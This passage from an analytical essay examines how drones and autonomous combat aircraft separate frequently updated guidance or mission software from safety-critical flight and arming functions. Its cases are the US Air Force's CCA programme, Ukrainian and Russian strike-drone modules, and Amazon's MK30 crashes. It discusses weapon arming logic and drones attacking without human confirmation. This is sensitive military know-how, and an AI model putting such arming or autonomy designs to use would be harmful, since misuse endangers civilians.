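The US military is also trying to avoid a separate arming controller for every drone. The US Army's *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* describes a common electronic device called HEX-ESAD and a family of plug-and-play warheads. The US Army's *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* says the Army is developing a device for drones that complies with MIL-STD-1316 and fits both existing and new munitions. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, reports on a list of suppliers, from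 Northrop Grumman to startups, competing to provide cheap payloads for any drone design.

A common arming controller that fits any drone could strengthen the partition. If the controller is part of the warhead, replacing the guidance computer does not change it, and the safe distance can stay matched to the size of the warhead. However, its designers can't assume much about how the drone takes off or how fast it flies. The controller must either measure everything it needs with its own sensors or rely on data from a drone its designers have never seen.

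Cost and speed will influence that choice. DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026) describes an effort by more than 1,200 organisations to agree on standard fuzes. Ben Harris, who heads the consortium, expects the government to guard safety "jealously" and industry to object that some demands are too hard and would slow production. He estimates that modifying an approved fuze could take 12 months and that a new type would be more complicated. During that time, the guidance software around the fuze could change every night.

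## Replaceable mission software on the US Air Force's drone wingmen

The US Air Force is applying a similar separation to whole aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry missiles. A fighter pilot gives a CCA basic directions, and onboard software works out how to follow them. That software must change whenever enemy tactics do, while the software that keeps the jet in the air should change as little as possible. The Air Force therefore treats them as separate products. The first batch has two aircraft, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril.

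### Mission autonomy and flight autonomy

Flight autonomy handles takeoff, following a flight path and landing, while mission autonomy carries out the task. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that tries out the aircraft, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. On a small drone, the guidance and perception software would handle mission autonomy, and the flight controller would handle most of flight autonomy.

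| | Flight autonomy | Mission autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flies the aircraft and keeps it safe | Turns an operator's directions into tactics and manoeuvres |
| Who writes it | The aircraft maker | Any of six approved companies |
| Who installs it | The aircraft maker | The aircraft maker |
| Intended pace of change | Slow | As fast as overnight |

*An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that Jensen hopes crews will be able to fly, criticise the software, send in their complaints and find an improved version the next day. Pilots are supposed to learn to trust the aircraft through repeated flights, and everyone else in the same airspace has to trust it to stay in its assigned block and keep its distance. But those flights test one version of the software. If the code that keeps the aircraft in its block changes overnight, the previous day's flights are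 weaker evidence that it will stay there, unless the flight autonomy enforces the block regardless of what the mission autonomy does.

Jensen compared mission autonomy to a student pilot who first learns to hold position and avoid traffic. This suggests that mission autonomy, the software that changes most, helps avoid collisions.

### What A-GRA standardises

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the interface between the aircraft's flight autonomy and its mission autonomy. The government owns it, so no supplier can use a private interface to shut out competitors. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed A-GRA and a kit for writing compatible software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The aircraft maker builds its flight autonomy to the standard and then integrates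 another company's mission autonomy, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) describes.

Liu and Noble (2026), in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, describe A-GRA as a messaging standard that works on any aircraft. The standard has made changes faster. Military Embedded Systems reports that replacing an operator's interface, which used to take four months, took under five hours in the laboratory.

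But a message standard alone does not ensure that the flight autonomy software rejects dangerous messages. In DARPA's first attack tests, the helicopter's flight computer executed whatever commands the hijacked mission computer sent.

Air Force documents also differ on how much a mission software update affects the rest of the aircraft. When the service published A-GRA in July 2026, it promised in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that mission software could be updated "without impacting airworthiness", an aircraft's official fitness to fly. Six weeks earlier, Liu and Noble had promised only "reduced" impacts for A-GRA. They claimed no impact only for a second standard, the Agile Mission Suite, because it isolates flight and safety functions from mission systems. The 2025 slides also mention "strong isolation" only for the Agile Mission Suite.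 Neither set of slides indicates whether the YFQ-42A or YFQ-44A uses that standard.

Mission software could plausibly have hidden dependencies that a correct interface would not reveal. For example, new software might win more simulated fights by turning harder and more often. Every message it sends would be valid, but the airframe would wear out sooner and the flight autonomy would spend more time in conditions that its testers rarely tried.

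### Software sold separately

In June 2026 the Air Force bought the aircraft and the mission software under separate contracts. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announced production contracts for both aircraft and a plan to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. The Air Force chose Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI for a pool of software suppliers, and may buy licences from any of them over six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month competitions. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

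The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets its operators' needs. This gives suppliers a strong reason to improve performance quickly, but the announcement ties no part of the fee to staying within safety limits. That is reasonable if the limits are in the flight autonomy, where a mission software company can't change them. However, Anduril and General Atomics each make an aircraft and its flight autonomy, and both are also in the mission software pool. If one company supplies both the flight and mission software, its engineers could solve a problem in the mission software by loosening a limit in the flight software. The contracts require continuous compliance with A-GRA, which should catch a private message between the two programs but not necessarily a loosened limit.

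### Two mission programs in one flight

On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and flew planned tests. Anduril then switched the aircraft to Lattice, the company's own mission software, which flew the same tests before the aircraft landed. Before the flight, the engineers had run Hivemind with the aircraft's flight control software in many simulations, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026).

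This is good evidence that the interface works, because the same flight autonomy could follow programs that two companies had written separately. The result was not unique to that pairing, since General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger had also switched between Hivemind and a government-owned program. Earlier that month, Collins's Sidekick had controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). The switch also mattered commercially. In February the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of aircraft, but by June Anduril was one of the three companies it was paying to compete.

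The flight is much weaker evidence about safety limits. Both programs worked as intended, and the published accounts include no command that the flight autonomy had to reject. To test the limits, engineers would have to make the mission software malfunction. They could have it command a turn that would overload the wings or a descent into the ground, or shut it down halfway through a hard manoeuvre. DARPA's red team tested the helicopter's camera partition in a comparable way.

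A planned switch is also easier to handle than a sudden failure. If the mission software stops without warning, the flight autonomy has to take over as the backup controller at whatever position and speed the aircraft has at that moment. A jet flying at 250 m/s covers 750 m during a three-second handover. That distance hardly matters high above the Mojave Desert, but it could cause a crash if the jet is diving near the ground.

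The tasks have since become harder. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in October that an F-22 pilot had taken tactical control of a YFQ-44A in the air. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Success at these tasks is evidence about the mission software, but only indirect evidence about what would happen if that software went wrong.

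### The YFQ-42A crash

The programme's most serious known failure came from the aircraft's flight software, not its replaceable mission software. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company and the Air Force jointly traced the accident to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). General Atomics changed the software, technical authorities approved the change, and flights resumed after about six weeks.

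Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) points out that the autopilot belongs to the flight autonomy and is separate from the mission software. So the fault was in the part that is supposed to keep the aircraft safe while everything else changes. No partition could have prevented the crash, because a partition protects the flight autonomy only from the mission software.

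The CCA needed new autopilot code because it had to fly more like a fighter, according to David Alexander, president of the General Atomics division that builds the aircraft. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that the company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on drones that stay up for a long time and don't manoeuvre hard. The new autopilot, designed to make sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, had flown only about 43 times. Even 43 flights without an accident would be consistent with a true crash rate of up to 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

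### How a wrong weight spreads through an autopilot

Alexander described the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design. An autopilot of this kind contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and runs it backwards. It starts with the acceleration it wants and calculates which control movements should produce it. Suppose it wants an acceleration a\* and believes that the aircraft's mass is m̂, when the real mass is m. It produces a force of m̂a\*, so the real acceleration is

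a = (m̂ / m) a\*

If the autopilot assumes 2,700 kg and the aircraft weighs 3,000 kg, the aircraft achieves only 90 per cent of the acceleration the autopilot commands. An error in the centre of gravity, the point at which the aircraft balances, can be worse because it makes the nose pitch up or down. If that point is 10 cm further back than the autopilot assumes, a 3,000 kg aircraft behaves as if a 150 kg load were pressing down 2 m behind the balance point. The autopilot can measure and correct such errors in flight, but just after take-off it has little height in which to do so. These figures are only illustrations. The size of the real error and how it brought the aircraft down have not been made public.

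The same wrong number can also weaken a safety limit. According to Alexander, the YFQ-42A has layers of envelope protection, which are limits that stop the aircraft from exceeding what it can withstand, and engineers have to program them into this same autopilot. Suppose the wings can bear a force F. The autopilot should then limit acceleration to F/m, but it sets the limit at F/m̂. If its corrections bring the aircraft up to that acceleration, the force on the wings is

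m × F / m̂ = 1.11 F

or 11 per cent more than they can bear. One error would have spoiled both the control of the aircraft and the limit meant to protect it, which makes it a common-cause failure inside the trusted part.

### Did the demand for performance cause it?

The review and the company agree that the fault was in the autopilot, which is strong evidence that it was. Alexander's account also supports the idea that performance demands led to the new code, since the company is unlikely to have replaced an autopilot that had flown 700,000 sorties if it could have handled a fighter's turns.

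It is less certain that the new design caused the error. According to the published finding, a miscalculation was to blame, but the finding does not establish that an older autopilot would have avoided it. Any autopilot that uses the aircraft's weight can use the wrong figure, and the mistake may have been in data someone entered rather than in the new part of the code. Alexander also had a reason to present the crash as an early problem with a new product, and mentioned haste as well as performance, saying "the customer says move quick, and we're moving quick."

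Still, the flight autonomy is a poor fit for a safety kernel, which has to be small. It has to take off, land and make fighter turns, which takes a lot of software, and performance requirements will keep adding more. Protecting it behind an interface keeps other companies' bugs out but doesn't make it simple.

Designers could put a smaller kernel and a backup controller inside the flight autonomy. The backup would not have helped with this fault if it had used the same wrong weight. It would need its own weight estimate, or enough margin to cope with any weight the aircraft can have. A simpler check would compare the aircraft's acceleration on the runway with the acceleration expected at the assumed weight, and abandon the take-off if they differed too much. That would catch a wrong weight but not a wrong centre of gravity.

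The aircraft's weight also links the mission software to the flight autonomy. A jet becomes lighter as it burns fuel, and its balance can shift when it fires a missile. If a mission update adds a new missile or changes the firing order, the flight autonomy needs correct weight and balance figures for it, even though its own code has not changed.

### The Air Force's reply

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who was in charge of buying the aircraft, said the response to the crash supported the Air Force's decision "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (Defense One, *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*). He also said the programme was set up to learn from "failing forward" (Breaking Defense, *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). The Air Force kept flying the YFQ-44A while the YFQ-42A was grounded.

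This is a reasonable argument for an uncrewed prototype. The program lost an aircraft and six weeks, but the crash exposed an error that might otherwise have appeared in a war, with live missiles on board. A longer review on the ground might not have found it.

The argument depends on finishing testing before operations begin, but the programme does not plan to keep the two separate. Slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* say that "schedule is sacred" and that "concurrency is expected", meaning that production starts while testing continues. The Air Force awarded the production contracts four months early, only weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. It also plans to field a basic version of the mission software and keep improving it, so crews will regularly fly new versions. Accepting risk in testing would then protect them only if the flight autonomy were stable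 by the time operations began and could contain whatever the new versions did.

### Who enforces the limits on weapons and airspace

In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes Gen. Dale White, who oversees the programme, saying the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person authorises the shot and sets its bounds, and the software then carries out the firing sequence.

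The announcement doesn't specify which component would stop an unauthorised shot. If the mission software checks for authorisation, any update could break that check. If a separate component blocks the weapon's release until it receives an authorisation that the mission software can't forge, updates to the mission software would leave the check intact. The Air Force describes earlier simulated tests in which the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. That is evidence against the aircraft failing to follow an order, but a separate test is needed for actions it takes without one, such as launching a weapon.

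Weapons have standards separate from A-GRA. Liu and Noble list one for the connection between aircraft and weapon and another for the modules inside a munition, such as its guidance and fuze. A priority for the second standard is to show, in simulation, that some modules can receive updates in flight. Liu and Noble do not name those modules in their slides. US fuze rules would exclude the arming logic, since they forbid reprogramming it.

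Public information on geographic limits is just as incomplete. Shield AI says that Hivemind can reroute around no-fly zones, so the mission software handles at least part of avoiding them. Liu and Noble list managing these zones among the A-GRA capabilities to be tested in flight, so the interface evidently carries messages about them. None of these documents says that the flight autonomy keeps its own copy of the zones and blocks entry to them, and neither does Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official overview of the standard. Shield AI's Resilient Shield monitors could do this, but the Air Force's announcements do not mention their use on the YFQ-44A.

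Moving the boundary check into the flight autonomy would protect it from mission updates but make it depend on the autopilot. To avoid crossing a boundary straight ahead, a jet in a level turn must start turning at a distance of at least

r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

where v is its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. At 250 m/s and n = 4, that is about 1,650 m. If the autopilot underestimated the weight by 10 per cent and did not correct the error, the jet would manage only n = 3.6 and need about 1,840 m. It would cross the boundary by nearly 200 m, even though the boundary check and the mission software had both worked correctly.

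## Add-on guidance modules in Ukrainian and Russian strike drones

The US Air Force had to write a standard before it could buy aircraft and mission software separately. In Ukraine, a similar division arose because companies and workshops build cheap attack drones from bought parts. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by live video, may have a flight controller from one company, a camera from another and a guidance module from a third. A separate board often arms the warhead. If software updates reach only the guidance module, the supply chain might by itself provide the partition that a safety kernel needs.

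### Separate makers and separate authority

When different companies make the guidance module and the arming board, the guidance company usually cannot rewrite the board's program, so a bad guidance update leaves that program unchanged. But a safety kernel must also be able to block an action, which depends on who or what may order arming and what the board checks first. A board that arms whenever the flight controller sends the command does not meet this requirement, even if a separate company made it.

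Two add-on modules from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law differ in how much control they have over the drone. One detects Russia's Shahed attack drones in thermal camera images and outlines them for the pilot. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, reports that it runs alongside manual control without interfering with it. A faulty update could therefore mislead the pilot but could not steer the drone. The other, TFL-1, flies the drone itself at the end of an attack, so a faulty update could send it to the wrong place. This difference may not last, because the developers want to add guidance and automated attack decisions to the detection module.

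The table applies the same distinction to arming. It sorts possible designs and does not describe any particular drone.

| Who can order arming | What a bad guidance update could do | If jamming cuts the link before arming |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, over a link that bypasses the guidance module and flight controller | Misdirect the drone, but not arm it | The attack fails |
| The operator, through the flight controller | Arm the warhead, if the flight controller accepts the same order from the module | The attack fails, unless another part can give the order |
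| The guidance module | Arm the warhead too early | The attack can continue |
| Any of these, but the board first checks conditions with its own sensors | Arm the warhead only when those conditions hold | Depends on who gives the order |

Only the last row describes a full safety kernel. The arrangement in the first row protects the operator from the software, but it does not protect the launch crew from an operator who arms too soon.

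Jamming gives designers a reason to let the guidance module arm the warhead. They can instead have the operator arm it while the link still works, which keeps the decision with the operator but means the drone flies the rest of the way armed and out of contact.

Buying parts from several companies can also create dependencies that no single company can notice. TFL-1 has a cruise mode, which keeps a jammed drone flying along its path until the pilot regains control. Suppose the maker of an arming board had assumed that a drone without a link soon comes down, so an armed warhead could never travel far unsupervised. Adding TFL-1 would make that assumption false without any change to the arming board, because a drone in cruise mode at 80 km/h covers 1.3 km in a minute.

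### The Fourth Law's TFL-1 and TFL-2

TFL-1 is an onboard computer with software that recognises and follows targets. The Fourth Law sells it as a hardware module or a software licence, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that it fits drones from more than a dozen makers. More than 30 Ukrainian military formations use it.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which control passed from the pilot to the module. In a field outside Kyiv, the pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed that the drone had locked on, and the pilot let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. TFL-1 normally takes over for the last 500 m.

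The pilot keeps some control after that, as long as the link works. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) describes a newer drone with TFL-1, the Kolibri 10 Advance from TAF Industries. Its pilot can lock on from up to 1 km away and move the aim point until the link fails. The drone then finishes the attack alone. The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis-10, has a top speed of 80 km/h. At that speed, it covers 500 m in about 22 seconds and 1 km in 45. If someone surrenders or an ambulance pulls up during that time, a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack.

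The company's head of testing told NPR that safeguards are in place and that humans select the target. That describes the current product, but probably nothing outside the updated software enforces human selection. The module receives the pilot's selection and runs the program that acts on it, so a different version of that program could act without a selection. This is an inference from the published descriptions, and the company may have a separate check that it does not discuss.

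The company's public plan starts with terminal guidance, followed by autonomous bombing, "search and destroy", navigation without satellites, and autonomous takeoff and landing. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent in July 2025 that terminal guidance was the first of five steps towards drones that fly missions without a pilot. If the later steps reach existing modules as software, the drones could stop requiring a human to select the target, with no change to their hardware.

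It is unclear exactly how often TFL-1 changes. Azhnyuk said in 2024 that the guidance layer was "continuously being refined", and NPR reports that the company's teams test the drones every day, but neither gives a release schedule. The Fourth Law writes the software, but a drone maker that buys only a licence may control when its customers receive a new version.

None of these accounts traces the path of the arming command in a drone with TFL-1. The path may differ between drones, because each maker fits the same guidance to its own design. One maker could use an arming board with its own sensors, while another could use a board that arms on the flight controller's command. A military would have to check each drone model, and check again when a maker changes suppliers.

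The evidence is better for TFL-2, the company's bombing module, which is designed to control a dangerous action directly, the release of a munition. The operator designates a target and switches on attack mode. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, TFL-2 then tracks the target, calculates where to release the munition, releases it, climbs away and returns control to the operator. The munition may have its own fuze that stays safe until it has fallen clear of the drone, but that fuze would not protect people below if the software released the munition in the wrong place.

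A separate component could withhold release until it received the operator's order, as on the Air Force's drone wingmen. It is not publicly known whether TFL-2 has such a component.

Separate suppliers can also merge. *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) reported in December 2026 that The Fourth Law was merging with Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras. The merger probably has little effect on independence, because Azhnyuk founded both companies in 2023. But if a safety argument relies on two parts having different makers, a business deal can invalidate it without an engineer's review.

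### Auterion's Skynode and Nemyx

Auterion, a company with roots in the open-source PX4 flight control software, sells a more integrated product called Skynode, which combines a flight controller and a companion computer in one unit. In July 2025 the company announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 Skynode kits for strike drones. In September it announced Nemyx, which coordinates attacks by several drones. Drones that already have Skynode can get Nemyx as a software upgrade.

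Skynode puts guidance and flight control in one unit, so they no longer come from separate suppliers. This does not have to make the drone less safe, because a single supplier can design and test a partition inside the unit, which is hard for a workshop that combines parts from companies that have never worked together. But the drone's buyer then depends on the supplier's partition and on who is allowed to update each side of it.

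Nemyx raises a different problem because it can change where a drone's orders come from. If an arming controller requires an operator's authorisation, and drones exchange messages about targets, the controller must be able to distinguish a person's authorisation from a message that another drone generated. A controller designed for a single drone and a single pilot may never have had to make this distinction.

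Auterion's two announcements are about guidance and coordination, so they provide no evidence about arming. They also do not show how often front-line units install new versions.

### The Russian module that investigators could read

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its own target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings of Ukrainian officials and of specialists who examined the wreckage. The operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and it selected the target on its final approach, using software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

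Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the same investigation, lists the evidence that no person was steering. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, civilian products that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the module was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images that helped the drone stay on course and code that showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

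This is strong evidence of what the modules were for. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the drone that killed the three people, because the newspaper's reporters photographed the modules from two other drones and the article does not show that drone's wreckage.

The module's terrain images and recognition software would need regular changes to match the route and the targets. Who prepares them, and how often, is not public. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, about two months before the deaths.

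Because the antennas were missing, no operator could have sent an order to arm the warhead or make it safe after launch. Either the launch crew armed it or an onboard device did. That device could have been the Jetson, but it could equally have been one that the Jetson had no influence over.

Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. This does not show whether they had a separate arming controller, because either a controller that withheld arming or a broken fuze could have caused the failure. The readable code does not show it either, because a separate controller would not appear in that code. People with access to the intact drones may know, but neither summary reports a finding about arming.

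A kernel with a minimum arming distance or a map of permitted areas would probably not have saved the three people, because the drone was far from its launch crew and had reached the neighbourhood its operators had chosen. Requiring fresh human authorisation near the target could have prevented the explosion, but a drone without a receiver cannot receive that authorisation. To add one, its designers would have had to give up the resistance to jamming that they gained by leaving out the radio.

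On 12 August, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported the same type of computer in a much larger weapon, a new Russian cruise missile. The agency says this may indicate the use of AI. Developers could reuse recognition software across such weapons, even though a missile and a cheap drone need different arming conditions.

### Jamming and strikes without confirmation

Jamming the radio of a drone that needs an operator effectively disables the drone, an industry source told Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends* in 2025. Terminal guidance solves this for the last few hundred metres. A drone that also selects its own targets does not need the link at all. This is its main advantage, and every safeguard that relies on a person interferes with it.

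Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a reported Ukrainian test from around mid-2024, in which ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their links, searched for targets and attacked without human confirmation. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), Kokhanovskyy said that operators flew other drones to the area afterwards and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

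If the report is right, the word "mode" suggests that confirmation was a setting that people could turn off without replacing any part. Something similar may apply to the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can work with or without a pilot, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Neither account indicates which component controls that choice. In a design with a safety kernel, turning off confirmation would require access to the kernel, and a guidance update would not be enough.

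Ukraine restricts autonomy in strike drones, but accounts of the rule differ. According to UNITED24 Media, the Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage. The first account is more plausible, because the state has approved drones with TFL-1, whose main function is to fly the final stage. Even under that account, a jammed TFL-1 drone complies only if verifying the target at lock-on is enough.

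Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. This is a fair criticism, though a kernel could guarantee only that the operator confirms, not the judgement behind the confirmation. The reported rule is an instruction to people, and the published accounts do not identify a component that enforces it.

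### What a separate device would cost

The Lupynis-10 costs about $480 with the TFL-1 guidance module included. The module reportedly raises a drone's price by 10 to 20 per cent, so it would account for roughly $44 to $80 of that total. An arming controller with its own processor and sensors could easily add the same amount.

The makers also say that TFL-1 makes missions two to four times as successful, although 24 Канал notes that they have not published how they tested this. If a $400 drone hits its target in 20 per cent of attacks, each hit costs $2,000. A module that adds 15 per cent to the price and doubles the success rate would reduce this to $1,150. Adding a $60 arming controller that fails to arm when it should in 2 per cent of attacks would raise it to about $1,330. These figures are illustrative, but any controller that adds to the drone's price and sometimes fails to arm when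 it should would raise the cost per hit.

A safety device also adds weight. The Kolibri 10 Advance carries 1 to 4 kg, and its range falls from 40 to 15 km as the load increases. NASA's Safeguard with its power-cutting unit could add up to 450 g, which is 11 per cent of the largest load and 45 per cent of the smallest. A device that only withholds arming would need less hardware than one that tracks a boundary.

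### Ukrainian approval rules

A new drone must be codified before Ukrainian forces can officially use it and buy it with state money. Rules the government adopted on 25 November 2026 make this much faster. The Ministry of Defence can approve a drone from the maker's documents within 10 working days, and the maker no longer has to wait for the military to establish a need for that model, according to Компьютерное Обозрение, a Ukrainian technology magazine. The prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said explosives would also get a clear procedure and deadline, according to the news agency Ukrinform.

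Delo.ua's *Міноборони допустило до використання 413 нових дронів* (2026) reported in July that the ministry had already approved 413 new drone systems that year, about two a day. That figure counts new models, not software updates, but it gives an idea of how many combinations of flight controller, guidance and arming board a reviewer might have to understand.

Ukraine had already removed other checks. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine scraps outdated drone rules to meet battlefield needs*, reported that the flight rules for state aircraft would no longer apply to single-use drones. *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) explains that units could not comply with some of the old orders because of intense combat, the number of drone types and fast-changing technology. Some orders were dangerous, such as one that required drones to carry their operators'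 contact details.

These accounts of the rules mention neither arming boards nor software updates, and none cites a warhead accident as a reason for the rules. Ukraine may well have technical requirements for arming boards in other documents, some of which could be secret. The documented procedure is fast and general, and differs sharply from the detailed reviews by US fuze boards.

It is also unclear what happens when an approved drone gets new guidance software. Small Wars Journal points out that military institutions write rules for a piece of equipment and then keep it in service, while a software update could greatly expand what it does a week later. If codification covers the model, a drone approved in July could be flying in December with software that nobody at the ministry has examined. If every update needed its own approval, 10 working days would be too slow for weekly updates,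 because two newer versions would be ready by the time the first was approved. A partition would let the ministry approve the arming board once while the maker kept updating the guidance software, but only if the maker's documents also covered the board's inputs from the rest of the drone.

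## Amazon's delivery drones and the removal of a backup landing sensor

A ministry can approve an arming board once and leave it alone only if it knows what the board measures for itself. Public accounts of Ukrainian and Russian drones seldom include this information, but two civilian accidents are better documented. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones switched off their motors in mid-air at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, after a software update caused them to misread their height. The previous model, the MK27, had simple switches that could have shown the reading was wrong, but Amazon had left them out of the MK30.

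### The two crashes

The fullest account is SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a copy of a Bloomberg article from May 2025. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a mock house, flew back to its asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m), it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same 183 feet (56 m) above a taxiway. Nobody was hurt. Without air drag, the falls would have taken 3.7 and 3.4 seconds, and the first drone would have hit the ground at about 36 m/s.

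Bloomberg saw documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents. According to those documents, the fault began in the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse, and the software took the false readings to mean that the drones had landed. DroneDJ (2025) adds that the update had made the lidar more sensitive.

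RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's database entry, gives the official probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. The entry mentions neither rain nor landing switches. The evidence about the switches comes from three anonymous people who spoke to Bloomberg.

Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that both drones were flying through light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both could be right, because a weather station can miss a light shower. For example, the weather data in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later MK30 crash at Pendleton came from a station a nautical mile away, 20 minutes after the accident.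 If there was no rain, something else must have triggered the false readings, but the official cause would still be the update.

### The vote on the MK27

The MK27 also used lidar to estimate its height. Two metal prongs, called squat switches, stuck out from its underside, and the ground pushed them in when the drone landed. Such switches are common in aircraft landing gear. One of Bloomberg's sources said the navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed.

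Let L, A and B stand for the lidar and the two switches, and give each the value 1 if it indicates the ground and 0 if it does not. The MK27's rule was then

L + A + B ≥ 2

A false lidar reading in the air contributes only 1, so it cannot confirm a landing unless at least one switch is also wrong. A software update that changes how the drone interprets laser reflections cannot push in a switch's metal prong.

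However, the MK27 did not have a safety kernel for its motors. The switches provided independent evidence, but the navigation system counted the sensors' votes, so an update to that system could presumably have changed the voting rule or ignored the switches.

### How the update reached the motors

On the MK30, a change to one sensor's software was enough to stop the motors:

1. Amazon installed an update that made the lidar more sensitive.
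2. In flight, the lidar registered a surface just below the drone. Raindrops probably reflected enough light to cause this, though the published accounts do not explain the physics.
3. The software calculated that the drone was at or near ground level.
4. The landing logic registered a touchdown. There was no switch left to contradict it.
5. The software stopped the motors, which is the right response to a real touchdown.

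As far as the published accounts show, the landing logic had not changed. It depended on the lidar almost never reporting the ground while the drone was in the air, and the update made that assumption false. This is a hidden dependency, like the stored stopping distance of 54 m.

The next table compares the two arrangements. Only the false lidar reading on the MK30 is known to have happened. The other outcomes are inferred from the reported vote and from the fact that no other sensor on the drone stopped the shutdown.

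| Situation | MK27, two of three sensors | MK30 in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In the air, lidar falsely indicates the ground | Motors keep running | Motors stop, as happened twice |
| In the air, lidar is wrong and one switch is stuck in | Motors stop | Motors stop |
| In the air, lidar is right but both switches are stuck in | Motors stop | Motors keep running |
| On the ground, lidar misses the landing | Motors stop | Motors may keep running |
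| On the ground, one switch fails to close | Motors stop | Motors stop |

The old voting system does better in two of these cases, worse in one and the same in the other two. Ice or a hard knock could jam both switches at once, and they would outvote a working lidar.

Some invented numbers give an idea of how much the vote was worth. Suppose each switch is wrongly closed on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other, and an update is so bad that the lidar always indicates the ground. The MK30 would then lose every drone. The MK27 would lose a drone only when at least one switch was also wrong, which has a probability of

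1 − (1 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.002

or one flight in 500. Two such losses in two flights, as at Pendleton, would have a probability of about one in 250,000.

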